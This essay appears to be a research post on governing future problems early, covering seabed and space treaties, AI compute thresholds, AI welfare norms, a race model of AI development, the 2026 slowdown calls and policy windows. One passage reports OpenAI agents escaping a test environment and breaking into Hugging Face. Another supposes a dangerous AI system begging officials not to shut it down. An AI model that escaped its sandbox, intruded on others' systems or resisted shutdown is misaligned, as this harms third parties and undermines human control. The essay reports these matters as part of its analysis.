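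Part XI gave control of seabed mining to a new body, the International Seabed Authority, with its own mining company, the Enterprise. Part XI also limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. The United Nations' *Section 3. Development of Resources of the Area* sets the nickel ceiling by fitting a trend line to 15 years of world consumption. Roughly, seabed miners could supply all the growth in demand from the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that.

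Suppose, using invented figures, that the world used 800,000 tonnes of nickel in 1984, that consumption grew by 4% a year and that mining started in 1990. The ceiling for 1995 would be:

- growth from 1984 to 1989 ≈ 173,000 tonnes
- 60% of the growth from 1989 to 1995 ≈ 155,000 tonnes
- ceiling ≈ 328,000 tonnes

The negotiators were writing rules for an industry that did not exist. They gave the Enterprise first claim on 38,000 tonnes and limited each mine to 46,500, which would have left room for six other mines of the largest permitted size.

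In July 1982 President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign the convention. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he conceded that demand did not yet justify mining and that nobody knew when it would. The conference had adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, but he pointed out that the countries that opposed it or abstained produced more than 60% of the world's economic output. His objections included the compulsory transfer of companies' technology and the lack of guaranteed access for future miners.

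The negotiators had foreseen that they might be wrong, and provided for a conference to review the mining system. If it could not agree within five years, three-quarters of the parties could impose amendments on the rest. But the conference was not due until 15 years after commercial mining began, so without any mining there could be no review. The amendment clause also made the rules harder to accept, and Reagan listed amendments without American consent among his reasons for refusing to sign.

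By 1990 the UN's secretary-general acknowledged that seabed mining was no longer expected before the next century. In talks over the next four years, participants identified nine problem areas, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*. On production limits and payments, they decided it was neither necessary nor prudent to write another set of detailed rules, and agreed only on principles to apply when mining was close. They also dropped the environment from their list because they no longer considered it controversial. By late 2026, 46 countries wanted to hold mining back, partly out of concern for the environment.

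The resulting *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (United Nations, 1994) cancelled the production ceiling, the compulsory technology transfers and the voting rule that Reagan had rejected. It also allowed a review at any time. The International Seabed Authority (2002) credits these changes with settling the differences with the industrialised states, including Germany and the United Kingdom.

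This case is partly encouraging, because governments replaced a badly designed scheme before any mine operated under it. The change was fairly easy because nobody was yet earning money under the old rules. Such changes become harder once contracts exist. Under the 1994 agreement, a new system of payments can apply to an existing mining contract only if the contractor chooses it.

But the United States still hasn't joined, and a law that Congress meant to be temporary remains in force there. Alberts and Alegría explain in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the 1980 law was supposed to let American companies explore and perhaps mine the international seabed only until countries agreed on a treaty. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up mining, and at least seven companies have since applied under that law. In the most sought-after part of the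 Pacific, the areas they have applied for or received are about half as large as those the Authority has assigned to its contractors. Some of the areas overlap, and some of the American applications cover seabed the Authority has reserved for developing countries.

By late 2026 nobody had begun commercial-scale deep-sea mining. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency in charge, had certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, and conservation groups sued over this in September (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). That decision may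 be only another certification, because an official promised to certify a first mining application within two months and issue a first permit within twelve (Van Dyke, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*).

The first draft is probably not to blame for all of this. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, which resolved most of Reagan's complaints, but the Senate never approved the convention. A better text in 1982 might have kept the United States in, or some senators might have opposed any international body with power over the seabed.

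### The Outer Space Treaty

The negotiators of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty attempted much less. The treaty has 17 short articles, and the one on property is a single sentence that forbids countries to claim the Moon or any other celestial body as their territory. The negotiators did not try to set a production ceiling for lunar metals. More than 110 countries have joined the treaty, including the United States, Russia and China.

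The Outer Space Treaty has lasted partly because it leaves the hardest question open. It bars countries from owning the Moon but doesn't settle whether a company can own the ice it digs up there. In 2015 the US Congress gave American companies that right, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The treaty's short text therefore also let norms form without negotiation among all the countries affected.

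Keeping an agreement short doesn't guarantee its success, either. The Moon Agreement of 1979 postponed detailed rules on mining until mining was about to become feasible, as a cautious drafter might recommend today. But it also declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, the principle behind the seabed rules, and none of the leading space powers ratified it. Governments may object to a rule because of who would benefit, even before anyone has worked out the details.

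### Training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers have already written into law the early idea that the amount of computation used to train an AI model can indicate its risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

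Lawmakers chose this measure because developers can estimate it before they train a model, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do. It also spares small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. When EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ in December 2023, probably only GPT-4 and one or two other models had passed it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

Other models can match the leaders while staying below the line. A common approximation is:

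training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of tokens

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available.

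The figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggest how quickly a fixed number goes out of date. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, while the largest training runs were growing about 4.5-fold. If both trends continued for three years after December 2023:

- a model as good as one that had needed 10²⁵ operations would need about 4 × 10²³
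- the largest training runs would be about 90 times bigger

Regulators should therefore keep lowering the threshold if they care about a particular dangerous ability and keep raising it if they want to cover only the leading developers, but updating it can't settle which of these purposes the law serves.

The legal power to update the threshold varies by jurisdiction. The European Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, usually within three months. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's abilities justify it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Even an annual review may be too slow during an intelligence explosion.

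The American number looks like a case of anchoring. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but lawmakers in California and New York still used its figure. They may have wanted to spare companies several different definitions, which is a sensible reason to copy a number, but copying it can also make it permanent.

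### The norms that form while people wait

While some people put off a question, others may settle it. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying AI legal personhood, well before anyone had a good account of which AI systems might have interests. If early ideas tend to stick, these laws may too.

Work on AI welfare could be useful without producing the right theory of digital minds, as long as the norms that take hold are better than those companies and legislatures would have set without it. Early advocates could fail to meet even this fairly low standard. If regulators protected any system that reported suffering, companies could win legal protection for their products by training them to complain, and officials might hesitate to shut down a dangerous system that begged them not to.

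This is a reason to begin with protections that cost little and that later governments can withdraw. In 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end abusive conversations, and promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. If those models turn out to have had interests, somebody could run them again and try to make amends. If not, the company will have wasted some storage. A right to vote would be much harder to withdraw, because digital minds could use their votes to keep it.

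### Rules designed to change

Lawmakers can give a rule an expiry date, so that its supporters have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to remove it. Congress set expiry dates for several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and then renewed them repeatedly, until an expanded power to obtain business records lapsed in 2020. Expiry dates can also remove good rules. If a safeguard against coups needs renewal every two years, and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that it survives five renewals is 59%.

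Drafters of agreements on problems that arise after an intelligence explosion should probably include more than one trigger for a review. The seabed conference depended on an event that never happened, and a fixed date might fall years after an intelligence explosion has begun. A space treaty could require a review in 2032 or when the space economy reaches a certain size, whichever comes first.

A commitment can also depend on what others do. The 1982 convention needed 60 ratifications from any countries, so it could take effect without the states most likely to mine the seabed. The 1994 agreement needed 40, including at least seven from countries that had invested early in seabed mining, five of which had to be developed countries. A treaty on claims to other star systems could be written to take effect only once every country able to launch a probe had joined. No country would then be bound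 while a rival able to launch a probe stayed free, but any country with that ability could block the treaty.

A temporary ban on new territorial claims can postpone the question of ownership without settling it. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, seven countries kept their claims but agreed that nobody would make new ones or enlarge old ones while the treaty was in force. More than 60 years later, nobody has had to decide who owns Antarctica. A similar outcome would be good for other star systems, unless the delay had serious downsides. A ban on new claims also favours whoever has already made some, so it works best if it starts before anybody has made a claim.

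### Viatopia

The same caution can apply to the choice of an overall goal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill proposes aiming for a society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. He contrasts this with utopianism, which aims for a particular final state, and with solving only the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks earlier utopias often look dreadful to later generations, and that solving problems one at a time helps little when many huge problems arise together and people have to choose between them.

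MacAskill's provisional description of a viatopia includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. A viatopia would also keep many different futures possible, which would favour a temporary ban on claiming star systems over a detailed plan for dividing them up.

MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn, but somebody has to design them before knowing whether they are any good. A council that protected open debate might define it badly and then resist correction for centuries. MacAskill could reply that a society able to reflect would notice and repair the fault, but it could do so only if the arrangements allowed that part to be changed. His conditions can also conflict. Keeping every kind of future possible might mean tolerating a group that wants to build a dangerous weapon,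 while keeping the risk of catastrophe very low would mean stopping it.

Some critics would rely on markets instead. If no single company or state controlled superintelligence and governments taxed activities that harmed others, competition might lead to good results without any grand aim. But the standard theorem behind this idea shows only that competitive markets, under ideal conditions, leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. That can be true even if one person owns nearly everything. The theorem also leaves out digital minds that can't own or buy anything.

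### Which early work is most likely to stick

Grants of property or power are the hardest to reverse, because they give someone a reason and the means to resist. Permanent title to an asteroid or a vote for every copy of an AI system would be a bad first experiment. Widely used technical standards are the next hardest. A number in a statute is easier to change, particularly if an agency can do it without a new law, and a company's policy is easier still.

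Tests, forecasts and lists of unanswered questions carry much less risk. If someone publishes a poor test of whether AI advisers flatter their users, other researchers can publish a better one the next month. Draft treaties are also fairly safe while they remain drafts, provided their writers state which parts they doubt and offer more than one version.

General concepts are harder to judge. Lizka and her co-authors think there is a case for working on them now, even for problems as distant as sharing out galaxies. But in the seabed negotiations, governments managed to change details such as the nickel ceiling, which they dropped after twelve years, while the principle of the common heritage of mankind survived every revision. The 1994 agreement expressly protects that principle from later amendment. A broad idea is less likely than a production formula to contain a specific mistake, but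 if it is mistaken, it may be much harder to remove.

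## Does drawing attention to the stakes speed up a race?

Even a sound idea can do harm if the wrong people act on it. A leader who reads a warning about armies that never disobey may decide to build one before anyone else does.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) uses the term "attention hazard" for cases where drawing attention to a fact can increase risk, even if the fact is already public. An adversary has many ways to do harm and has to search for the best ones, so a good list of a country's weaknesses saves him time. Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy often backfires, because people tend to assume a hidden idea is valuable.

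His definition covers only true information. But a false belief that somebody else is about to win can start a race just as easily.

### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down:

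score = ability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If its safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

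If all the teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3, then with e at 1 the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3. At any higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake the leader. The chance of disaster is then 70%. With e at 0.5, the second team has less to gain from overtaking, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6.

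Averaged over all possible abilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when µ is 2:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' abilities | 42% | 23% |

Knowledge raises the risk here because a team that learns the race is close knows that a small cut in safety could decide it. But knowledge can also lower the risk. When µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own ability and 42% if each knows both teams' abilities.

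The information in this model is about the teams' abilities, not about what the winner gets. The prize matters through enmity, which depends on how teams value the three outcomes:

enmity = (value of winning − value of losing) ÷ (value of winning − value of disaster)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two teams value winning at 100, losing at 20 and disaster at 0. Enmity is 0.8, and if they know each other's abilities, the risk is about 35%. Different kinds of writing could change this in different directions:

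- If the teams become convinced that the loser gets nothing, enmity rises to 1 and the risk to 42%.
- If they become convinced that a disaster would be far worse, at −100, enmity falls to 0.4 and the risk to 19%.
- If they become convinced that the loser would still get 80, enmity falls to 0.2 and the risk to 10%.

Drawing attention to the stakes speeds up a race when it persuades people that winning is much better than losing. Telling them that superintelligence will be ten times as valuable for winners and losers alike does not speed it up.

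Attention could also bring in new competitors. In the model, when enmity is 1 and no team knows any team's ability, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60%. The model is crude because it assumes that every team understands its own risks and that teams can't negotiate, but it helps show which messages are likely to be dangerous.

### The fear of a German bomb

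In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had mostly written. It warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. People often cite the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

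Einstein's letter to Roosevelt had a modest direct effect. Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for experiments. He approved a much larger effort only in October 1941, after British physicists had calculated that a bomb was feasible. They also feared a German bomb, and they had begun their work without Einstein's help. This shared fear probably mattered much more than the letter.

The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered fission in December 1938 and Germany had a nuclear programme. But early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. A small research effort continued, but it never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were.

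The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. Almost no one else left, and the first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

Secrecy did not keep others out of the race either. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so his letter may not have been decisive, but it is a clear example of the danger Bostrom describes.

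### How warnings helped create AI companies

Warnings about superintelligence helped start some of the leading AI companies. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a 2010 conference linked to the institute where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of AI. Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI that December.

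Altman's email, which came out years later in a lawsuit, is unusually good evidence because he was not writing for the public. He had read the warnings, decided that nobody could prevent the technology, and concluded that he should compete. In 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He may have been partly teasing, since Yudkowsky wanted the opposite.

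Anthropic began from a similar line of thought. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worked on AI's risks since 2016 and wanted to show rivals that a company could build the technology carefully. He concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's approach leads others both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence.

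It is harder to say how much the warnings sped up the arrival of powerful AI. DeepMind's founders already wanted to build general AI. Researchers showed in 2012 that neural networks trained on graphics chips could beat older methods at recognising images, and Google's researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Neither advance depended on fears about superintelligence. The warnings clearly influenced who founded these companies and may have brought large investments forward by some years, but they did not create the technology or the commercial demand for it.

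### "Situational Awareness" and the Manhattan Project proposal

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay, "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that superintelligence would soon follow and give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and expected the US government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He also argued that a comfortable lead would give America time to be careful.

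That November, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission had given little evidence that China's government was racing to build it.

It is plausible that the commission would have proposed something similar without Aschenbrenner, even though the timing suggests his influence and people in Washington certainly discussed his essay. The commission's job was to consider the risks China posed, and the United States had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump had drafted an order for several "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. Aschenbrenner probably did make the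 idea of a race to AGI more vivid and more respectable.

His essay and the commission's proposal also provoked opposition. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a Manhattan Project for AGI would invite sabotage from rivals. Trump launched his Genesis Mission that November and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission's stated purpose was to use AI for scientific discovery.

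### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

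Their reasoning was similar to the race model's. All the companies might be safer if everyone slowed down, but a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then setting limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him.

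Trump did not. He told reporters the next day, "Whoever wins AI wins," and said that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* adds that he called the concerns "a hoax", and that his former AI adviser David Sacks told companies to slow down if they were scared but to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

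Companies took small steps of their own later in the autumn. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Also on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

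The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer of a 14-day wait inadequate. Amodei himself recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Häggström thinks it would be optimistic to assume even six more generations of models before AI becomes extremely dangerous. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. So far, calls for a slowdown have changed what company leaders say much more than how fast they work.

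### Whether warnings or incidents changed minds

Warnings alone had failed to slow AI development before. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training the largest models. More than 30,000 people signed, but AI companies carried on, and the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". Over 50,000 people later signed the institute's call for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, with no obvious effect on development.

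The 2026 statement had far fewer signatures, but it came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Amodei says he changed his mind because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

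The incident cannot explain everything, because on 4 June, more than six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. Amodei also said that no safety incident caused the later delay in training. Sacks suggested that companies were worried about legal liability.

Earlier warnings probably affected how people interpreted the incident. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, so executives could have treated it as an ordinary security failure. But many had read for years about AI systems escaping control, and they saw a small example of something they already feared. If the warnings did shape their reaction, they were useful long after people seemed to have ignored them. Trump, however, had access to the same news and drew the opposite conclusion, so an incident doesn't determine how a leader will respond.

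The company leaders were also responding to the danger of losing control of AI, while Trump was talking about the prize. This fits the race model, in which fear of disaster lowers enmity and fear of losing raises it. But it is only weak evidence, because a president and a chief executive differ in many other ways.

### How much attention one more paper adds

By late 2026 almost everyone in power already knew that AI matters, without researchers having to tell them. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% in a day and Nvidia fell 9.3%. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* linked the fall to fears of tighter scrutiny and slower development.

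One more essay saying that superintelligence would bring enormous power therefore adds very little. If 95% of the officials who might act on the idea already know it, an essay that reaches all of them informs only 5%. Bostrom would add that the essay might also make the idea more prominent for the other 95%, but it has to compete for their attention with a president who repeats the same message on television.

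If nearly every official has already heard the general warning, repeating it will do little good as well as little harm. The value of a new piece of writing depends on whether it adds something that helps people protect themselves more than it helps them compete.

### Where the hazard may remain

Drawing attention to the stakes is riskier when the topic is less familiar. Many governments may not have considered that a country could use a lead in rockets to lock its rivals out of space. A report that explained this well could persuade one government to try it and others to hurry to act first. This risk is greater because an early claim is valuable only if it comes before everyone else's. Arguing for a temporary ban on claims also draws attention to what a country could gain, but it at least offers governments an alternative to racing.

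Research on AI-assisted coups has a similar difficulty. The idea that obedient machines could replace soldiers who refuse orders is simple and already public, but a detailed account of which officials a president would have to bypass, and in what order, could serve as a manual. Researchers can often publish a safeguard without detailing how to carry out a coup. For example, a would-be dictator would learn very little from a proposal that military AI systems must refuse orders to arrest legislators.

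Most work on how to treat digital minds seems to carry little risk of speeding up a race, because being the first to protect them gives no competitive advantage. A company might use the research to evade those protections by training its systems to hide signs of distress, but this would not make AI development faster. Tests of whether AI advisers flatter their users and tools that help officials check arguments are also unlikely to make anyone hurry.

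### Lowering the hazard

Writers can stress how much even the loser would gain, and ideally propose a way to make the winner share. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which would lower enmity or reduce the number of teams.

Writers should also check whether the rival is as close as people fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely. If that is right, slowing American AI would also slow Chinese AI somewhat, and the United States could lose less of its lead than many people assume. The estimate could be wrong, but similar work during the race for the atomic bomb might have reduced some of the fear that drove it.

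When the details are dangerous, choosing who hears them can help, though the most senior audience is not always the safest. A researcher who has found a weakness in the safeguards against a coup should probably tell legislators, judges and military lawyers before the president's staff, some of whom might be tempted to use it. Private briefings also have drawbacks, because fewer people can find mistakes in the work and rivals may take the secrecy as a sign of something sinister, as Flyorov did.

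Bostrom notes that a vivid description can affect people in ways that dry prose does not. Somebody who wants a treaty on space resources would probably attract more readers by describing at length what it would be like to own the Solar System. But a plain account of what the treaty would forbid, and how countries could detect violations, would give readers less reason to want the Solar System for themselves.

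## Proposals prepared in advance for a moment of political opportunity

A government with no interest in a treaty on space resources today may want one within weeks if a rival claims part of the Moon. Its diplomats would have little time to decide what the treaty should contain, so they would probably start from an existing draft. Drafting proposals before such policy windows is one way to do useful work on a problem that nobody in power is yet willing to solve.

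### Kingdon's model

The political scientist John Kingdon described how policy windows open in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Using 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s, he concluded that three processes run largely separately:

- Problems: officials overlook most bad conditions until a disaster, a striking statistic or a stream of complaints makes them pay attention.
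- Proposals: specialists pass ideas around for years, and the ones that last are usually workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians.
- Politics: elections, new appointments and changes in the public mood alter what leaders are willing to do.

Reform becomes likely when somebody connects all three, for instance by persuading a newly elected leader that an old proposal would solve the problem in this week's news. The window soon closes, because attention moves on or officials feel they have done enough. Some windows are predictable, such as the renewal of an expiring law.

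In Kingdon's account, proposals often exist before the problem they end up solving, so advance work can be useful even without feedback. The drafter has to guess what kind of decision a government will face, but not when. If a sound proposal takes a year to write and the policy window stays open for two months, someone who starts when it opens will finish ten months too late.

Any single proposal may still never meet a policy window. If each of 20 proposals independently has a 5% chance of meeting one within ten years, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real figure is probably lower, because one crisis may open windows for several proposals at once, while a quiet decade opens none. Kingdon's model also explains past reforms better than it predicts new ones, and people rarely write histories of proposals that never met a window.

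### What makes a proposal ready

A proposal is ready when officials could begin carrying it out soon after a leader agrees to it. It needs a text that a legislature could pass or a minister could sign, a cost estimate, an agency with the staff and legal power to act, and supporters who will argue for it in the first week.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Doomsday Book* (2006) is a collection of documents and memoranda that the bank's lawyers kept ready for emergencies. The 2006 edition was version 4.1, so the lawyers had evidently been revising it in calmer times.

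Drafters can test whether a proposal is ready by giving it to the officials who would carry it out and asking what they would do on the first day. This provides some of the quick feedback that Dickens finds missing about whether people could use the proposal, but it doesn't show whether the proposal is a good idea.

### The Treasury's plan for a banking collapse

After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, two US Treasury officials, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo on what the government could do in a worse emergency. They called it "Break the Glass". Swagel (2009) recalls that it went through more than a dozen versions in March and April as they discussed it with the Federal Reserve. It gave four options:

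- buy the banks' bad mortgage assets
- insure those assets
- buy stakes in the banks themselves
- refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee

Swagel and Kashkari had in mind a $500 billion fund but saw no prospect that Congress would approve it. Their boss, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, preferred to buy the assets, according to *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) by Jester, Nason and Norton, who worked on the rescue at the Treasury.

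Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Five days later, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. The House of Representatives rejected the resulting bill on 29 September, share prices fell almost 9% that day, and Congress passed an amended version on 3 October.

The Treasury then put aside the plan it had asked Congress to fund, which was to buy mortgage securities. That plan required designing auctions for more than 20,000 different securities, and advisers thought that even small test auctions would have to wait until December. Buying stakes in banks was simpler and achieved more per dollar. Jester and his colleagues estimated that a dollar of new capital could support $8 to $12 of lending, so $250 billion could support $2 trillion to $3 trillion. They designed the programme in ten days. The law allowed the Treasury to buy bank stakes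 because negotiators had widened the definition of "troubled assets" to include any financial instrument that the Treasury needed to buy to keep markets stable.

The memo was therefore far from a finished plan. Kashkari later described it as ten pages with "No details, just concepts" (McCormick 2023, *Break the Glass*). It had a rough cost and an agency to carry it out, but no legal text and no supporters in Congress. The lack of a text caused trouble in September, when the three-page request would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Many people were outraged, and Congress added several layers of oversight. A draft written in April with sensible oversight might have avoided some of that anger, although it would hardly have won over members who opposed any bailout.

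The Treasury might have made the same choices without the memo. Investors had already been suggesting that it buy the bad assets, and on 8 October Britain announced its own plan to put capital into banks. But officials at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had at least discussed the main options before they had to choose. The memo took a few weeks of work, which would be worthwhile even if it saved only a day or two in a crisis like that one.

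### The pandemic playbook

In 2016 staff at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the US president, wrote the 69-page *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats*. They foresaw the right kind of danger, naming novel coronaviruses among the pathogens to worry about. They listed questions to ask, agencies to consult and decisions to make at each stage of an outbreak.

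Politico reported in March 2020 that the Trump administration had failed to follow the National Security Council's pandemic playbook. Officials answered that the playbook was dated, according to KFF Health News' *NSC's Pandemic Handbook Listed Out Step-By-Step Instructions For The White House* (2020). The Covid Crisis Group, a panel of experts led by the historian Philip Zelikow, later wrote that the playbook "did not actually diagram any plays" and was "a blank page" on how to contain a pandemic heading for the United States, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the COVID War* (2023). Politico and the group may both be right, since officials can ignore a document that would not have helped them much.

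The group's verdict is a little harsh. The playbook stated that its checklist was not a comprehensive plan of operations, and officials were meant to use it alongside other plans. But those plans didn't make the country ready either. Zelikow said in GBH's *What lessons have we learned from the COVID pandemic* (2023) that the United States had the best science and was willing to spend the most money, but did not know what to do and was not prepared to do it.

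Pooled testing shows what a real "play" might have contained. A laboratory mixes samples from ten people and tests them individually only if the mixture is positive. If 1% of people are infected, independently of one another, the average number of tests per person is:

1/10 + (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20

The same supplies can therefore test about five times as many people. In 2016, someone could have done this calculation, chosen the laboratories and drafted the approvals. Instead, a charitable foundation and a blood bank in San Antonio improvised a pooled testing laboratory during the pandemic. It returned results within about twelve hours and helped the city reopen its schools.

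The Treasury's memo probably did better partly because the people who wrote it were still there to use it. Six months after they began, they still worked for the same secretary, who had asked for options, whereas the playbook passed to a new administration. President Obama's aides ran a pandemic exercise for the incoming team in January 2017, but nobody interviewed for the Center for Presidential Transition's *Before Trump's inauguration, a warning* (2020) claimed that one meeting could have changed much three years later.

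The Treasury also had an easier task because it needed money and legal authority, which Congress can provide with a vote. Congress also approved enormous spending in March 2020, but no vote could produce reliable tests or trained contact tracers by the following week. A plan to limit AI-assisted coups by changing military contracts is like the bank rescue in this respect, while a plan to inspect every large data centre is more like pandemic defence.

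### From regulatory markets to SB 813

One AI proposal from an academic paper has already become law. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (January 2020) and expanded it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures can't turn broad goals into technical rules fast enough, but that leaving the rules to industry would be undemocratic. They propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license several private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and a regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its licence.

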